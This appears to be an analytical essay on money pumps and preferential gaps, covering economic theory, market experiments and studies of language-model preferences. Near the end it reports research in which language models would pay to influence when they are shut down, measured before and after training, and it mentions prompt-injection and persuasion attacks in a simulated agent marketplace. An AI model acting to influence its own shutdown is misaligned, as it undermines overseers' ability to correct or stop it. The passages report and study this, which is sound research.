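### Three responses to the same offers

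Suppose the agent starts with A. The adversary offers B in exchange for A plus $1, then A in exchange for B plus $1, and so on. The agent can't rank any offer against what it would hold at that point, because a dollar is too little to settle the choice between A and B. Whether it loses money depends on its rule for making choices.

| The agent's rule | What happens | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accept every unranked trade | It accepts every offer | It loses $1 a trade, without limit |
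| Trade only for something strictly preferred | It refuses the first offer | It keeps A with $0 |
| Follow Thornley's policy | It accepts B with -$1 and refuses A with -$2 | It keeps B with -$1 |

The loss is unlimited if the agent never runs out of money and the gap stays $5 wide. But a real agent might care more about each dollar as it became poorer, which would narrow the gap.

An agent that trades only when it strictly prefers what it would get won't lose money, but it would still miss the gain in a single-sweetening pump. In the terms of *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, this agent is unexploitable but not opportunistic.

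Laibson describes two ways economists use money pumps to rule out unusual preferences. One argument is that people who make losing trades will go bankrupt, so they won't matter much in the economy. The other is that we rarely see such trades, so the preferences behind them must be rare. Neither inference is safe for preferential gaps, because all three agents in the table have the same preferences but only one goes bankrupt. If we saw no endless losses, we could conclude that agents like that one are rare, but not that preferential gaps are rare.

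In *On money pumps*, Cubitt and Sugden (2001) formally define invulnerability to money pumps and add a separate requirement of maximal opportunism. They show that behaviour can meet both requirements while satisfying none of the usual assumptions about consistency. To show that an agent's choices follow a single ordering of its options, they need two conditions beyond maximal opportunism. With those conditions, the choices also satisfy the sure-thing principle, which plays the role of the independence axiom for events whose probabilities aren't given.

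An adversary can't count on profiting from an agent just because the agent is inconsistent. The adversary also has to know how the agent will respond to a series of offers.

### One swap at a bad price

Thornley's policy still lets an adversary make money once. Suppose the first offer is B with -$4, instead of B with -$1. The agent can't rank this against A with $0, and it hasn't turned anything down, so it may accept. The adversary earns $4 but can't continue, because the agent will no longer accept A with less than $0 or B with less than -$4. Adding a third good doesn't help the adversary if every gap is $5 wide. The agent would strictly prefer the A it gave up to the third good with -$5, so its total loss stays below $5.

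Under the usual definition of a money pump, the agent isn't exploited when it pays $4 to go from A to B. It doesn't prefer keeping A to having B and being $4 poorer, so it hasn't ended up with something it considers worse than what it could have kept. A buyer with complete preferences might also pay $4 to exchange A for B, and that wouldn't be exploitation if B was worth $4.50 more to them.

But the buyer with complete preferences gains 50 cents' worth from the deal, while for the agent with the gap, the swap is a gain worth $1 by one utility function and a loss worth $9 by the other. If the agent gave the functions equal weight, it would refuse. This would be a sensible way to avoid the worst prices, but an agent that always did it would have complete preferences.

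The answer changes if another seller would have given the agent B in exchange for A and $1. The agent could then have had B at a loss of $1, which it strictly prefers to B at a loss of $4, so it has followed a dominated plan. The policy prevents this only if the agent has already turned down the cheaper offer. An agent that checks other offers before trading would avoid the extra loss. Whether the $4 swap counts as exploitation therefore depends on the agent's alternatives, which an adversary has a reason to hide.

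Separate records create a more serious weakness. Suppose a company has one branch that owns an A and another that owns a B, and each branch follows Thornley's policy using only its own records. The first branch gives the adversary its A and pays $4 for a B, then the second gives the adversary its B and pays $4 for an A. Each branch has made one permissible trade, but the company still owns an A and a B and has lost $8. If the branches shared their records, the policy would forbid the second trade, because the company strictly prefers what it owned at the start to what it would own afterward.

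### Chance and design

How much an agent loses also depends on whether the offers arrive by chance or by design. Suppose that ordinary trading brings an agent 10,000 offers, and that 1% of them involve goods it can't rank. That makes 100 offers. Suppose 5% of these, or five, open a pair of trades like the single-souring pump, which costs a dollar if the agent accepts both. If it tosses a fair coin for each trade, it accepts both a quarter of the time. Its expected loss is

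10,000 × 0.01 × 0.05 × 0.25 × $1 = $1.25.

Suppose that an adversary makes all 10,000 offers, following the sequence in the model and repeating any offer that the agent refuses. The agent accepts about half of them and pays a dollar each time, so it loses about $5,000. These figures are invented, but they show why a low rate of accidental losses is weak evidence about the danger from an adversary. The second loss is 4,000 times the first. A factor of 2,000 comes from every offer being a losing one, instead of one in 2,000, and a factor of two comes from the agent paying for each trade it accepts, whereas before it lost money only if it accepted both trades in a pair.

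The adversary may need some of the offers to find a gap. If the agent can't rank one in every hundred pairs of goods, and testing a pair takes ten offers, the search will take about 1,000 offers on average. The remaining 9,000 would bring in about $4,500. The search therefore reduces the adversary's gain only a little if the agent keeps trading indefinitely.

The cost of searching for a gap matters more if the agent notices its losses. Suppose each offer costs the adversary two cents to make, and the agent stops trading with anyone who has taken $20 from it. A search that takes 1,000 offers would then cost $20, which is the most the adversary could earn from that agent. So an agent that checks its balance regularly might discourage adversaries without changing its preferences or how it chooses. This protection weakens if the adversary already knows where the gap is or can exploit the same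 gap in many agents.

The agent's rule for choosing matters even more. An agent that trades only for what it strictly prefers loses nothing to the 10,000 designed offers. An agent that follows Thornley's policy loses a dollar, or just under $5 if the adversary charges as much as possible for the first swap.

### When sellers compete

In these examples, the agent can trade only with the adversary. In a market with many sellers, others may offer the agent better terms. Laibson and Yariv (2007), in *Safety in Markets*, proved that in a competitive market, under certain assumptions, no consumer makes a series of trades that leaves her with strictly less than she started with. The theorem covers people whose tastes change over time, even if they are wrong about how they will behave later.

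Laibson's slides illustrate this with a consumer who has 3 units to consume on day 1, 2 on day 2 and 1 on day 3. Each day, she gives each later day half as much weight as the current one. On day 1 she cares equally about days 2 and 3, and she wrongly expects to feel the same way on day 2. When day 2 comes, she cares twice as much about it as about day 3. The table shows how much she has for each day.

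| | Single seller | Competing sellers |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 3, 2, 1 | 3, 2, 1 |
| After the first day's trade | 2.91, 1.46, 1.46 | 3, 1.5, 1.5 |
| After the second day's trade | 2.91, 1.84, 0.92 | 3, 2, 1 |

With a single seller, she pays to even out the last two days, then pays again to undo the change, and ends up with less on every day. If sellers compete, she can make both trades one for one and end up where she started. Even a single seller couldn't have exploited her if she had correctly predicted her own behaviour.

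A trade at market prices exchanges things of equal market value. If prices stay the same and the consumer spends everything she has, her final holdings must be worth as much as her original ones, so she can't have less of one thing without having more of another.

*Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* (Selden and Wei, 2015) sets out the theorem's assumptions. Consumers must know current and future prices, and these must not change as time passes. Each consumer's utility at each date must be a sum of separate amounts for each day, so that consumption on one day doesn't affect how much she values consumption on another.

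The theorem can fail without this separation. In a counterexample from Laibson and Yariv, a consumer cares on the first day only about consumption on the third day. On the second day she also cares about that day's consumption, and the more she has to spend, the less she may leave for the third day. So she may do best to throw away some of her wealth on the first day. Selden and Wei show that separation isn't always necessary. Some other kinds of changing tastes also prevent the loss, because they lead to the same choices as a single, unchanging utility function.

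Yariv and Laibson (2004), in *Safety in Markets*, an earlier version of the paper, found that trading costs weaken the protection by making sure losses plausible, but only for people with mistaken beliefs about their own future behaviour. A competitive equilibrium may also fail to exist. Gabrieli and Ghosal show that when people have perfect foresight but their preferences are inconsistent over time, there may be no prices at which markets clear and everyone makes their best choice.

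Competition doesn't prevent every bad outcome either. In another of Laibson's examples, a consumer starts with 2.5, 2 and 1.5 units for the three days and ends up with 3, 2 and 1. This isn't a sure loss, because she has more on the first day. But by her preferences on each of the three days, she would have done better to keep what she had.

Sellers can also compete on the visible price while making their profit from hidden charges. Laibson describes a model of this he developed with the economist Xavier Gabaix. As an illustration, suppose a bank account costs $100 to provide and half the customers pay $60 in fees they didn't expect. Competition pushes the advertised price down to $70. Careful customers pay that and spend perhaps $10 worth of effort avoiding the fees. A bank with no hidden fees would have to charge $100, so it couldn't win them over. If it warned the other customers about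 the fees, they would learn to avoid them too and stay with their current bank.

Laibson and Yariv's theorem assumes that people have a complete ranking at each date, even if the ranking changes, so it doesn't directly cover preferential gaps. *The opportunity criterion* comes closer, because it doesn't assume that people's preferences are coherent. In its model, rational traders compete to profit from consumers who aren't rational. The outcome meets a standard based on people's opportunities, and one interpretation is that competition makes the overall effects of money pumps benign.

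In the cash model, competition should also help an agent with a gap. The agent can't rank A against B, but it always prefers a cheaper B to a more expensive one. If one dealer charges a dollar for the swap, another can attract the agent by charging 50 cents. If swapping costs the dealers nothing, competition should push the fee towards zero, and an agent that swapped back and forth all day would lose almost nothing.

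This protection depends on prices staying the same. Suppose that B costs $3 more than A on Monday, and A costs $3 more than B on Tuesday. An agent that accepts unranked trades might pay $3 to exchange its A for a B, then another $3 to trade back. It would lose $6 even though every dealer charged the market price and nobody was trying to exploit it.

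## What has been measured in people, markets and AI models

The agents in those calculations are imaginary. Experiments on real agents could show how common preferential gaps are and how much money they cost. Most studies instead check whether a set of choices fits a single ranking, which tests for cycles, or calculate how much an inconsistent chooser could have saved.

Because a single choice can't reveal a gap, how much an experiment can show depends on the answers it allows.

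| What the experimenter does | An indifferent agent | An agent with a gap |
|---|---|---|
| Makes the agent pick one option | Picks either | Picks either |
| Lets the agent pick several options | Picks both | May pick both |
| Allows the answers "equal" and "can't decide" | Answers "equal" | Answers "can't decide", if it reports accurately |
| Lets the agent pay a little to decide later | Doesn't pay | May pay, if it expects more thought to help |
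| Improves one option slightly, then makes the agent pick | Picks the improved option | May still pick either |

Only the last design tests the definition of a gap directly, and it needs many repetitions if the agent picks at random.

### People

People's answers often depend on how someone asks the question. Cailloux and Destercke describe a 1988 study by Tversky and colleagues, in which people considered two programmes for a polluted beach. One would clean the whole beach for $750,000 a year, and the other would clean part of it for $250,000. When 104 people chose between them, 48% took the complete clean-up. Another 170 people filled in a missing figure to make the two programmes equally good, and the experimenters inferred each person's preference from that figure. Only 12% of this group favoured the complete clean-up.

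Incomplete preferences could explain why the two versions of the question got different answers. Suppose someone would pay an extra $300,000 for the complete clean-up, would refuse to pay an extra $700,000, and can't say what they would do in between. In the study, the complete clean-up costs $500,000 more, so they can't rank the programmes, and the form of the question may determine which they favour. But different people answered the two versions, so the study doesn't show that anyone was undecided. Each person might instead have had two definite rankings, one for choosing and another for filling in figures.

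Someone who ranks two bets one way when choosing between them and the opposite way when pricing them is open to a money pump. For example, they may choose a safe bet over a long shot, yet price the safe bet at $4 and the long shot at $6. A trader can sell them the long shot for $6, swap it for the safe bet, then buy the safe bet back for $4, leaving them with neither bet and $2 less. Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien (1985) and Chu and Chu (1990) traded experimentally against people with reversed preferences like these. These trades exploit a cycle, because at every step the person either prefers the trade or thinks the price is fair. They don't test what happens when the person can't rank the options.

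Cailloux and Destercke count reversals as evidence of incomplete preferences, but they define incompleteness more broadly. For them, a person prefers one option to another only if the attraction lasts for a reasonable time and survives irrelevant changes in how the options are presented. Someone whose answer changes with the wording therefore has no preference between the options, even if a small improvement to one of them would have settled the choice under either wording.

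They also mention two methods for finding gaps more directly. Deparis and colleagues (2012) studied how people behave when they may state that two options are incomparable. Danan and Ziegelmeyer (2006) proposed treating two options as incomparable if a person will pay a small amount to postpone the choice. Paying to wait makes sense for someone who expects to make up their mind, but not for the egg's owner, who may have thought about the album for years. The payment method would therefore miss the most persistent gaps. It might also count people as having a gap when they are only waiting for information.

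Gerasimou (2021), in *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, let 138 subjects choose more than one item from each of 50 menus of consumer goods. Most came close to maximising a utility function, and most revealed at least one indifference, typically more than three. If they had been allowed only one item from each menu, some of these ties would have looked like strict preferences or inconsistency. But a person who can't rank a mug against a pen may also choose both, so the design doesn't distinguish indifference from the lack of a preference ranking.

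Other experiments measure how far people's choices depart from any single ranking. In *Ever since Ellsberg*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) analysed an experiment in which 154 people repeatedly divided a budget among three assets. Each asset paid out in one of three possible states. The subjects knew that the second state had a probability of one third, but not the probabilities of the other two. Prices varied between decisions, which gave people many opportunities to contradict themselves.

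Only 20 of the 154 participants made choices that fitted some utility function perfectly. For the others, Dembo and colleagues measured the size of the inconsistency by calculating how much each budget would have to shrink for the contradictions to disappear. A score of 0.95 means a 5% reduction, so that person may have wasted up to $1 of every $20. This is an estimate, and nobody in the experiment tried to take that money from the participants.

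People did worse against the stricter standard of expected utility with equal probabilities for the three states, with only 28.6% scoring above 0.9. When Dembo and colleagues allowed a wider class of utility functions, including ones that use several estimates of the unknown probabilities, 68.2% scored above 0.9. An agent with several probability estimates may be unable to rank two options, but many models in this class still rank everything, so the higher share does not show that people's preferences have gaps. One of these models values each option at the lowest expected utility that any of the estimates gives it, which produces a single number for each option.

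### Purchases in a market

The economists Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011) developed a money pump index and applied it to supermarket purchases. According to *Revealed preference with optimal transport*, their index averages the amount an arbitrageur could extract from each cycle of trades that would exploit an inconsistency. That newer paper instead uses the total profit from the best trading strategy.

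One of its examples, with fruit added, works like this:

| Day | Price of an apple | Price of an orange | What the shopper buys | What she pays | Cost of the other day's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $1 | $2 | 1 apple, 2 oranges | $5 | $4 |
| Second | $2 | $1 | 2 apples, 1 orange | $5 | $4 |

If the shopper had bought the two baskets in the opposite order, she would have paid $8 instead of $10. An arbitrageur could keep the difference by selling her the basket she wants for $5 on the first day and buying the other basket for $4, then doing the reverse on the second day. The arbitrageur would end up with the same stock of fruit and $2 more.

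A positive index therefore means that someone could have supplied the same goods for less and kept the savings. To do so, an arbitrageur would need to know what the shopper plans to buy, and have a spare orange on the first day and apples that will keep until the second. The data include only the shopper's purchases at shelf prices, not any trades with an arbitrageur.

The total measure can also be positive when the shopper's preferences are complete and consistent. Suppose she buys one bag of coffee at $2 and then, after a pay rise, two bags at $3 each. She spends $8, although two bags at the lower price and one at the higher would have cost $7. The total pump is a dollar, but buying more coffee when one has more money isn't irrational. The index of Echenique and colleagues avoids this result because it counts only purchases that contradict each other.

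A shopper who chooses based on last week's prices can also produce a positive total, even if she has a single utility function. But a shopper with a gap in her preferences may score zero because she always settles it the same way. So neither index measures gaps, although both can reflect some of their effects.

The optimal-transport paper shows that, over a long enough period, an arbitrageur who knows only how often each price and each basket occurs can earn as much per day as one who foresees every purchase. This assumes that the pattern of purchases stays the same, but a shopper who noticed the arbitrage might change her habits.

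### Language models that have to choose

The best-known evidence that language models have complete preferences comes from *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025). The study tested 23 models on 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. The models saw two outcomes at a time and had to answer A or B. Mazeika and colleagues repeated the questions and swapped the order of the options, which gave them a probability for each choice.

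In the largest models, fewer than 1% of the sampled sets of three outcomes formed a cycle. Larger models were also more decisive, which Mazeika and colleagues treat as a proxy for completeness. They mention preferential gaps in their account of the theory, but a model's answers can't show a gap if it may answer only A or B. A model with a gap could appear completely decisive by following a fixed habit, such as always taking the album.

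Their statistical model can hide gaps as well. It assigns each outcome a utility with a mean μ and a variance σ², and predicts that a language model will choose x over y with probability

Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose that the egg and the album have equal means, that the bottom of the fraction is 2, and that an extra dollar adds 0.1 to the egg. The predicted chance of choosing the egg rises from 50% to 52%. An agent with a gap that tosses a coin would stay at 50%, and telling the two apart would take more than two thousand answers. A close fit to the data is therefore compatible with both.

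More recent models give similar results in this format. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) tests seven models, including DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.4-mini, on their preferences among religions, animals, countries and policies. A single ranking for each model and subject predicted 94.4% of new choices on average, and at least 88.9% in every case. The models also passed checks for transitivity. But if such preferences can fail to become incentives, as the title suggests, an adversary can't assume a model will make the trades its answers imply.

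*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026), by contrast, suggests that language models' preferences may have gaps. It uses choices between pairs of items from four sets of 50, and finds that several orderings predict these choices better than one. An agent with incomplete preferences can similarly be represented by a set of utility functions. However, two of the four sets concern city populations and the half-lives of atoms, where several orderings would suggest ignorance rather than a gap in preferences. The experiment also varies the wording of the questions, so a model might have a complete ranking under each wording that differs from one wording to another.

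Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked 12 models to choose between investment portfolios with different expected returns and levels of risk, answering with a single letter. When two choices implied a third, Claude 4.5 Haiku made the implied choice 85.7% of the time, and four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, always did. They also report a score for completeness, but it measures only how reliably a model answers with one of the permitted letters, so a model that always answered A would get a perfect score. Llama 3.1 70B scored badly because it gave about a quarter of its probability to other answers.

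Offered the same portfolio under two letters, Gemma 4, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite consistently favoured one letter. Buchanan and Foster see no economic harm in this, because the model gets the same portfolio either way. This habit could do harm if position also settled choices between options that a model can't rank. In the single-souring pump, an agent that always takes the option in a certain position would make both losing swaps every time if the adversary put each new offer there. Buchanan and Foster warn that a trader could take money from a model with cyclic preferences, but their experiment included no trades.

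Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested six models for consistency by asking how much a person would pay for flights, apartments and hotels. If the person would pay $300 for one room and $250 for another, they should pay $50 to switch from the second to the first. The models' answers often failed such tests by a wide margin, so no single utility function could reproduce the answers.

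An assistant that relied on such answers could lose its user's money. Suppose it used the two prices above but valued the move from the original room to the better one at $80. A trader could charge the user $80 for that move, buy the better room back for $300 and sell the original one for $250, leaving the user $30 poorer. But the loss would come from valuing one thing in two ways, as with the bets on the coin, so it isn't evidence of a gap. The models were also judging what a person would want, not what they preferred themselves.

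### Models that may decline to choose

Forcing a model to choose matters less if it would have given the same answers freely. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 24 models by adding two neutral options, "Equal Preference" and "Depends". When comparing values such as truthfulness and privacy in the abstract, the models chose a neutral option 48.2% to 100% of the time, depending on the model.

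They then asked the models about concrete dilemmas. Variants of Mistral-3-8B gave neutral answers to nearly all of them, while LLaMA models still mostly picked a side. When models could answer the abstract questions neutrally, their remaining answers better predicted their forced choices in the dilemmas. For LLaMA-3.1-405B, the correlation between the rankings from the abstract questions and the dilemmas rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. This suggests that the forced answers to the abstract questions had mixed some fairly stable priorities with many arbitrary picks.

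*Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) reports that GPT-4o seemed to value human lives differently depending on nationality when it had to answer on a four-point scale, but consistently valued them equally on a five-point scale with a neutral middle option.

These results make it hard to infer complete preferences from forced choices, but they don't establish that the models have gaps in their preferences. An indifferent agent would also answer "equal". A model may answer "depends" only because the question left out something important, since whether truthfulness matters more than privacy varies from case to case. Developers may also have trained the model to avoid taking sides on such subjects. To separate these possibilities, an experimenter would need to fill in the details, improve one option slightly and see whether the model still declined to choose.

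Models also have trouble recognising gaps in other people's preferences. In *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026), models read a description of someone's preferences and had to compare two bundles of goods. In one test, the description left the comparison open, so the correct answer was "can't decide". The two models in that test almost never gave that answer, although they got every matching question right when the description did settle the comparison. Rewriting the preferences in ordinary language didn't help. If a person with such a gap lets one of these models trade for them, the model may therefore act on a ranking the person never had.

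### Improving one option

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) come closest to a sweetening test in *Incoherent Values?*. They took outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most attractive. They kept 100 of these "ladders" after checking their quality, then had models choose between every version and each of 30 unrelated outcomes 20 times, reversing the order in half the trials. A model passed the test for a ladder and an unrelated outcome if improving the ladder's outcome never made the model choose it less often.

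The 16 model configurations passed 59.5% of the time on average. When they compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they picked the better version an average of 97.3% of the time. Letting a model reason before answering often helped.

| Model | Passed without reasoning | Passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
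| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Ajayi and colleagues interpret the failures as incoherence. If a model chooses A over B but chooses B over an improved version of A, its choices form a cycle, which would be a more serious weakness than a gap in its preferences.

Some failures could still come from gaps in preferences. An agent that tossed a fair coin at every step would choose the seven versions about equally often, but it would almost always fail because chance would make some later figures lower than earlier ones. Ajayi and colleagues found that the models usually chose the same option in nearly all 20 trials, which is some evidence against this explanation. A model with a gap could also pass. If it always took the first option listed, it would choose each version exactly half the time, and constant figures count as never falling.

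Improving an outcome did notably little to change how often Opus 4.6 chose it over unrelated outcomes, although the model ranked the steps of each ladder almost perfectly. An agent with gaps in its preferences would behave this way, but so would an agent with strong preferences, because no step on the ladder would be good or bad enough to change its choice. To tell these apart, researchers would need to look at the pairs where the model's choices were close to even, and give it a "no preference" option.

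The failures were most common for outcomes about personal freedom and religion, and least common for those about life and species. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that the models reproduce disagreements in their training text. That would fit an agent that switches between sets of values, which is also one way to describe an agent with gaps in its preferences. *Incoherent Values?* can't show which description is better, because all its questions require a choice.

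The results of such tests also vary a good deal with the prompt, the model version and the subject. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) recommends treating them as diagnostics of a particular trained system, not as evidence that a language model has a stable utility function.

### Agents trained to lack a preference

Thornley's shutdown proposal is instead to create a gap in an agent's preferences, in this case between shorter and longer runs, and then see how the agent behaves. Thornley and colleagues report the first experiments in *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*, where simple agents moved around small grids. The reward function penalised an agent for repeatedly choosing runs of the same length, so it did best by varying the length while pursuing its goal well in each run, and the agents learned to do both.

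In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) extended the method to larger reinforcement-learning agents and to two language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They also put the language models in a new situation, where a model could give something up to influence when it was shut down. The results are in their online summary.

| Model | Average probability of influencing shutdown | Share of prompts where this was the likeliest choice |
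|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | fell from 0.62 to 0.30 | fell from 0.59 to 0.01 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | fell from 0.42 to 0.23 | fell from 0.53 to 0.00 |

The first column of figures is more relevant to an adversary than the second, although the second looks like near-complete success. If a model pays with probability 0.30 each time, someone who can repeat the offer will soon get it to pay. An agent with exactly the preferences Thornley wants wouldn't pay if the cost left it worse off no matter when the shutdown came.

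Random choice between run lengths doesn't by itself prove that an agent has a gap in its preferences, since an indifferent agent might also choose randomly. Cullen and colleagues' way of measuring performance helps a little because, as *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) points out, they judge an agent relative to the length of its run. An agent gets no credit for picking a length that offers more reward, which should make it less sensitive to small improvements in one length.

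The training also rewards random choice, the habit that made the egg's owner vulnerable. An agent that chooses at random between a short run and a long one might later choose at random between the long run and a slightly worse short one. Thornley's policy requires the agent to remember what it has turned down, and rewarding random choice wouldn't teach it to do that.

### An adversary who uses the gap

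*Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a Microsoft project, simulates a market in which AI assistants order food for consumers from AI agents that represent restaurants. Its manipulation tests use psychological persuasion, fake credentials and prompt injection (hiding instructions in the text an agent reads). These attacks don't depend on incomplete preferences. An assistant with complete preferences could lose money to any of them, just as Bales said of fraud. The project also examines whether agents favour offers that arrive first or rank higher in a search. This is more relevant here, because such a bias could determine which trade an agent makes when its preferences don't settle the choice.

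No one in these experiments on AI models found a gap in a model's preferences, confirmed that it was a gap, and then exploited it for profit. Existing methods could be combined to test this. An experimenter could look for pairs where a model declines to choose, improve each option in turn to rule out indifference, and then give the model one item and offer the two swaps of the single-souring pump without announcing the second in advance. A second set of runs with the same offers in random order would show how much of the loss came from the adversary's planning.

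A small test would be enough. If the model accepted each swap with 50% probability, 17 runs would give a 99% chance that it ended at least one run with a worse version of what it started with. A model that never did so might be following a protective rule, or might refuse every trade it can't rank. The single-sweetening pump would help to distinguish these two explanations.
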